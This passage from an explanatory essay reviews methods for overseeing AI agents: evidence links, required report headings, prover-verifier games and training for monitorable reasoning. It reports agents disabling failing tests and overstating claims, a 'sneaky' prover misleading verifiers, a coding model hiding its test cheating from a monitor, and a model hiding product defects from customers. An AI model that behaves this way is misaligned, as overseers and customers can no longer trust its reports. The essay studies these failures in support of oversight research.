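A claim can go too far even when its link is valid. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a report concluding that one way of building image models looked more promising than designs based on Stable Diffusion. The report cited a paper whose model beat a Stable Diffusion model in human evaluations, but a table in the same paper showed a lower score on a benchmark. A reader who saw only the human evaluations would have thought the claim was well supported.

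To find such cases, the researchers had one model search the cited documents for support and a second model search them for counter-evidence. A judge then compared each conclusion with what both had found. It rated about a quarter of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol as materially overstated, and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

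Omissions are harder to handle, because a summary has no claim that could link to an event it leaves out. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* includes a type of evidence for missing required actions, but somebody must first specify what the job required. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that can reveal some gaps by showing live copies of the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters in place. When one agent answered from memory a question about bars near a Philadelphia museum, the tool had no page to show, which would have warned the user.

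A language model chooses the pages that HANSEL displays. In 96 tasks, it found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, so it missed about one in seven. HANSEL also leaves out abandoned plans and blocked pages by design. These omissions keep the display short, but a similar tool for the billing job might drop the failed refund tests, which were the first sign of trouble.

### Whether people open the evidence

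People rarely follow links to sources in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI-written overview. Even people asked to judge an answer often don't open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They used ChatGPT's references most, but clicked on only about 12% of them.

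Putting the evidence on the same page seems to help a lot. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI system's fact-checks. They could open two supporting documents without leaving the page, and 64% opened both for every claim. A written explanation reduced this checking. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation. Participants in the HANSEL study opened the evidence in every trial, but a researcher was watching and had asked them to submit correct answers.

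A busy manager probably checks less than these participants did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checks and rules of thumb. If one of 40 claims in a report is false and the manager opens the evidence for five at random, they have a 12.5% chance of opening the evidence for the false one.

Opening the evidence doesn't guarantee a better judgment either. The 14 people in the HANSEL study took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the tool and 168 seconds without it. Their confidence was also higher with the tool, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8, but the difference in their accuracy, 82% compared with 75%, could be due to chance.

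Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 12 people a checklist of a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. With it, people found errors in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but their overall accuracy was about the same (77% compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The checklist was designed to follow the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly considered complete got a green tick. Links to tool outputs would avoid some of these false ticks.

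Trust is a poor measure of whether links to the source text help overseers catch mistakes. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time, but neither result shows that the experts caught more mistakes.

### Questions on demand

An overseer could also ask the agent directly. In CTXGAP, agents correctly answered 93.6% of questions about their work, while their reports supported answers to only 52.0%. Xu and colleagues obtained the higher figure by copying the agent's session at each snapshot and questioning the copy.

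However, those questions were written by a model that had read the full record. A manager who reads "I adjusted the refund tests" may ask what changed, but has no reason to ask about refunds if the report never mentions them. The agent also answered while the whole job was still available to it, so it might do worse in a later session with only written notes.

A fixed list of questions would remove some of the guesswork. After every job, the agent could have to say which tests it disabled or changed, which requested files it didn't open, what failed, and what it assumed. There seems to be no published test of such a list, but a rough calculation shows what its value would depend on. Suppose the list covers a share $c$ of serious faults, the agent answers correctly 93.6% of the time, and the manager notices a clear answer 95% of the time. Then

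$$P(\text{catch})=c\times0.936\times0.95\approx0.89\,c.$$

The manager catches about 53% of serious faults if the list covers 60% of them, but only about 18% if it covers 20%. Choosing the right questions therefore matters much more than slightly improving the agent's answers, and the list needs updating as new kinds of fault appear.

A second model could choose the questions for each job. If it reads only the report, it has no more access than the manager to what the report omits, although it may follow up on vague phrases more persistently. If it reads the log, it can find the disabled tests, but the company has to pay for it to process every line. Its instructions also matter, because a model told to look only for support could easily miss evidence against a claim. Singha Roy and colleagues gave their second model the specific task of finding such evidence.

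### What a report must contain

A company can also require reports to put failures, departures from instructions, unverified steps and remaining risks before achievements. The billing report would then open with "I disabled all 30 refund tests because they kept failing", so a manager who read only the first line would see it. Shortening the report to fit a length limit would also remove achievements first.

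Yang and colleagues recommend that when an agent says it has completed a task, it should state what work was required, which conditions it tested and which checks remain. They also suggest that the agent keep to the problem the user raised. In one case, a user reported exactly where a fresh build still failed, and a useful reply would have made that the next thing to check.

Assumptions belong on the list too. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. For six users, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but only three of them noticed. A required line for assumptions might have alerted the other three.

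The best evidence on structured reports comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested adding summaries to agents' original reports. The table shows how well a model could then answer questions about facts it couldn't infer from other information.

| Added summary | Median length in characters | Score on facts that can't be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.7% |
| Free summary | 1,573 | 3.1% |
| Short summary of commonly missing kinds of fact | 1,461 | 11.0% |
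| Structured summary | 3,184 | 28.1% |
| Long summary of commonly missing kinds of fact | 5,694 | 60.2% |

The structured summary did much better than the free one, but it was also twice as long, so the comparison can't show how much the structure contributed. The short targeted summary is a fairer comparison because it was slightly shorter than the free summary, and it still recovered more. But targeting gave no detectable advantage in the equal-length rewrites of whole reports.

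None of these tests used human readers or varied whether failures came first. Putting failures first is sensible, but there appears to be no direct evidence that it helps people catch more of them.

Required headings also can't make an agent report a fault it hasn't recognised, such as an obsolete tax rule. But an entry such as "disabled tests: none" is a definite claim, like a row in a facts box, and a program could check it against the log.

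### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this with grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions when playing a helpful role and incorrect solutions when playing a sneaky one. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

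As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained only to get the right answer, a shortfall the researchers called a legibility tax.

A developer could try to avoid this drawback by leaving the original model alone and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form, but the rewritten solution would be a summary that could omit or misstate how the first model reached its answer. Prover-verifier games also need problems with known answers, which nobody has for the whole billing system.

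### Training for monitorability

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model when its chain of thought was informative about its output. They measured this with the estimate of conditional mutual information described earlier, which compares several attempts at the same prompt. The method needs neither known answers nor a reader's verdict.

The researchers wanted to improve the least informative texts, not just the average, and to prevent the model from inventing a private code. They therefore solve

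$$\max_\theta\ \mathrm{LCVaR}_\alpha(r_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(O\mid X,Z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(O\mid X,Z)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward for each chain of thought. $\mathrm{LCVaR}_\alpha$ concentrates training on the lowest-scoring share $\alpha$ of these chains, usually 75%. The constraint limits how far the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, can differ from the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, in the outputs $O$ that follow a given prompt $X$ and chain of thought $Z$.

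A simplified example shows why the constraint discourages codes. Suppose the original model, after writing "blue", would round each line half the time and round only the total the other half. Training could turn "blue" into a code that always means rounding each line. The divergence would then be

$$D_{\chi^2}=\frac{1^2}{0.5}-1=1.$$

A code word that picked out one of eight equally likely outputs would have a divergence of 7. Writing "I will round each line" adds no divergence if the original model already rounds each line after writing that. The experiments set the limit $\epsilon$ between 0.4 and 1, so the constraint restricts codes but doesn't rule out very simple ones.

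Anwar and colleagues applied this training to the version of GPT-OSS-120B whose reasoning they had shortened. They combined the 0-to-4 ratings for legibility and coverage into a monitorability score, $M$, and measured the median length of the reasoning, $L$. They then calculated

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{M_{\text{post}}-M_{\text{short}}}{M_{\text{original}}-M_{\text{short}}},\qquad \text{savings kept}=\frac{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{post}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{short}}},$$

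where "short" is the shortened model and "post" is the same model after the new training.

| Benchmark | Score before and after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 3.79 → 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 3.96 → 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 → 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

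On GPQA-Diamond, the new training raised the score from 3.48 to about 3.66. The training questions also came from GPQA, which may partly explain why the other two benchmarks improved less. A simple reward for writing more was also competitive, so this test doesn't show that developers need the more complicated method to undo the effects of shortening.

Two other experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, a small coding model had learned to pass visible tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor. The new training raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A model rewarded just for length wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1% and the model wrote far fewer correct programs.

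In the other experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned to hide product defects from customers. Training with the constraint reduced explicit denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. But the constraint made the training less effective at reducing denials, since training without it eliminated them completely.

A chain of thought can become more informative because the model discloses what it was already doing or because its behaviour changes. Both seem to have happened in the coding experiment, where the model cheated in 26.6% of attempts, down from 86.3%. Developers who use this training should therefore retest the model's behaviour, as they should after training for brevity.

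None of these experiments involved an agent working on a long task. Anwar and colleagues expect that extending the method to such tasks would take more and more computation, because it requires sampling and scoring many alternative continuations. They also don't yet know how well the gains would hold up under further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor.

### Persuasive accounts and true ones

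Training an account to satisfy its reader may make it persuasive without making it true. The sneaky prover showed this directly when it learned to write wrong solutions that people found harder to reject. Anwar and colleagues also cite work in which training against a monitor taught a model to keep misbehaving in ways that were harder to see. The risk is probably greatest for explanations built mainly around what makes sense to the reader. Meske and colleagues, for instance, favour plausibility in context over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate.

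In prover-verifier games, the verifier trains against deliberately misleading solutions, so empty but convincing arguments should become less effective. That expectation is reasonable for school maths, but the verifier learns only from the tricks that the sneaky prover discovers, and a more capable model may find others.

The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* handles this problem better because no reader or monitor judges the text during training, so the model isn't rewarded for persuading one. In the coding and customer-support experiments, the reasoning came to influence the output more and to agree with it more often. On three safety benchmarks, its measured influence didn't increase, although monitors became better at predicting whether the answer would be safe.

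Even this method rewards a text for predicting what the model will do, whether or not it gives the real reason. "I round each line separately, following accounting convention" predicts the billing agent's code just as well as a sentence that mentions the former employee's comment. The two would earn about the same reward, although only the second is faithful. To tell them apart, an overseer could delete the comment, rerun the job several times and see whether the agent still rounds each line.
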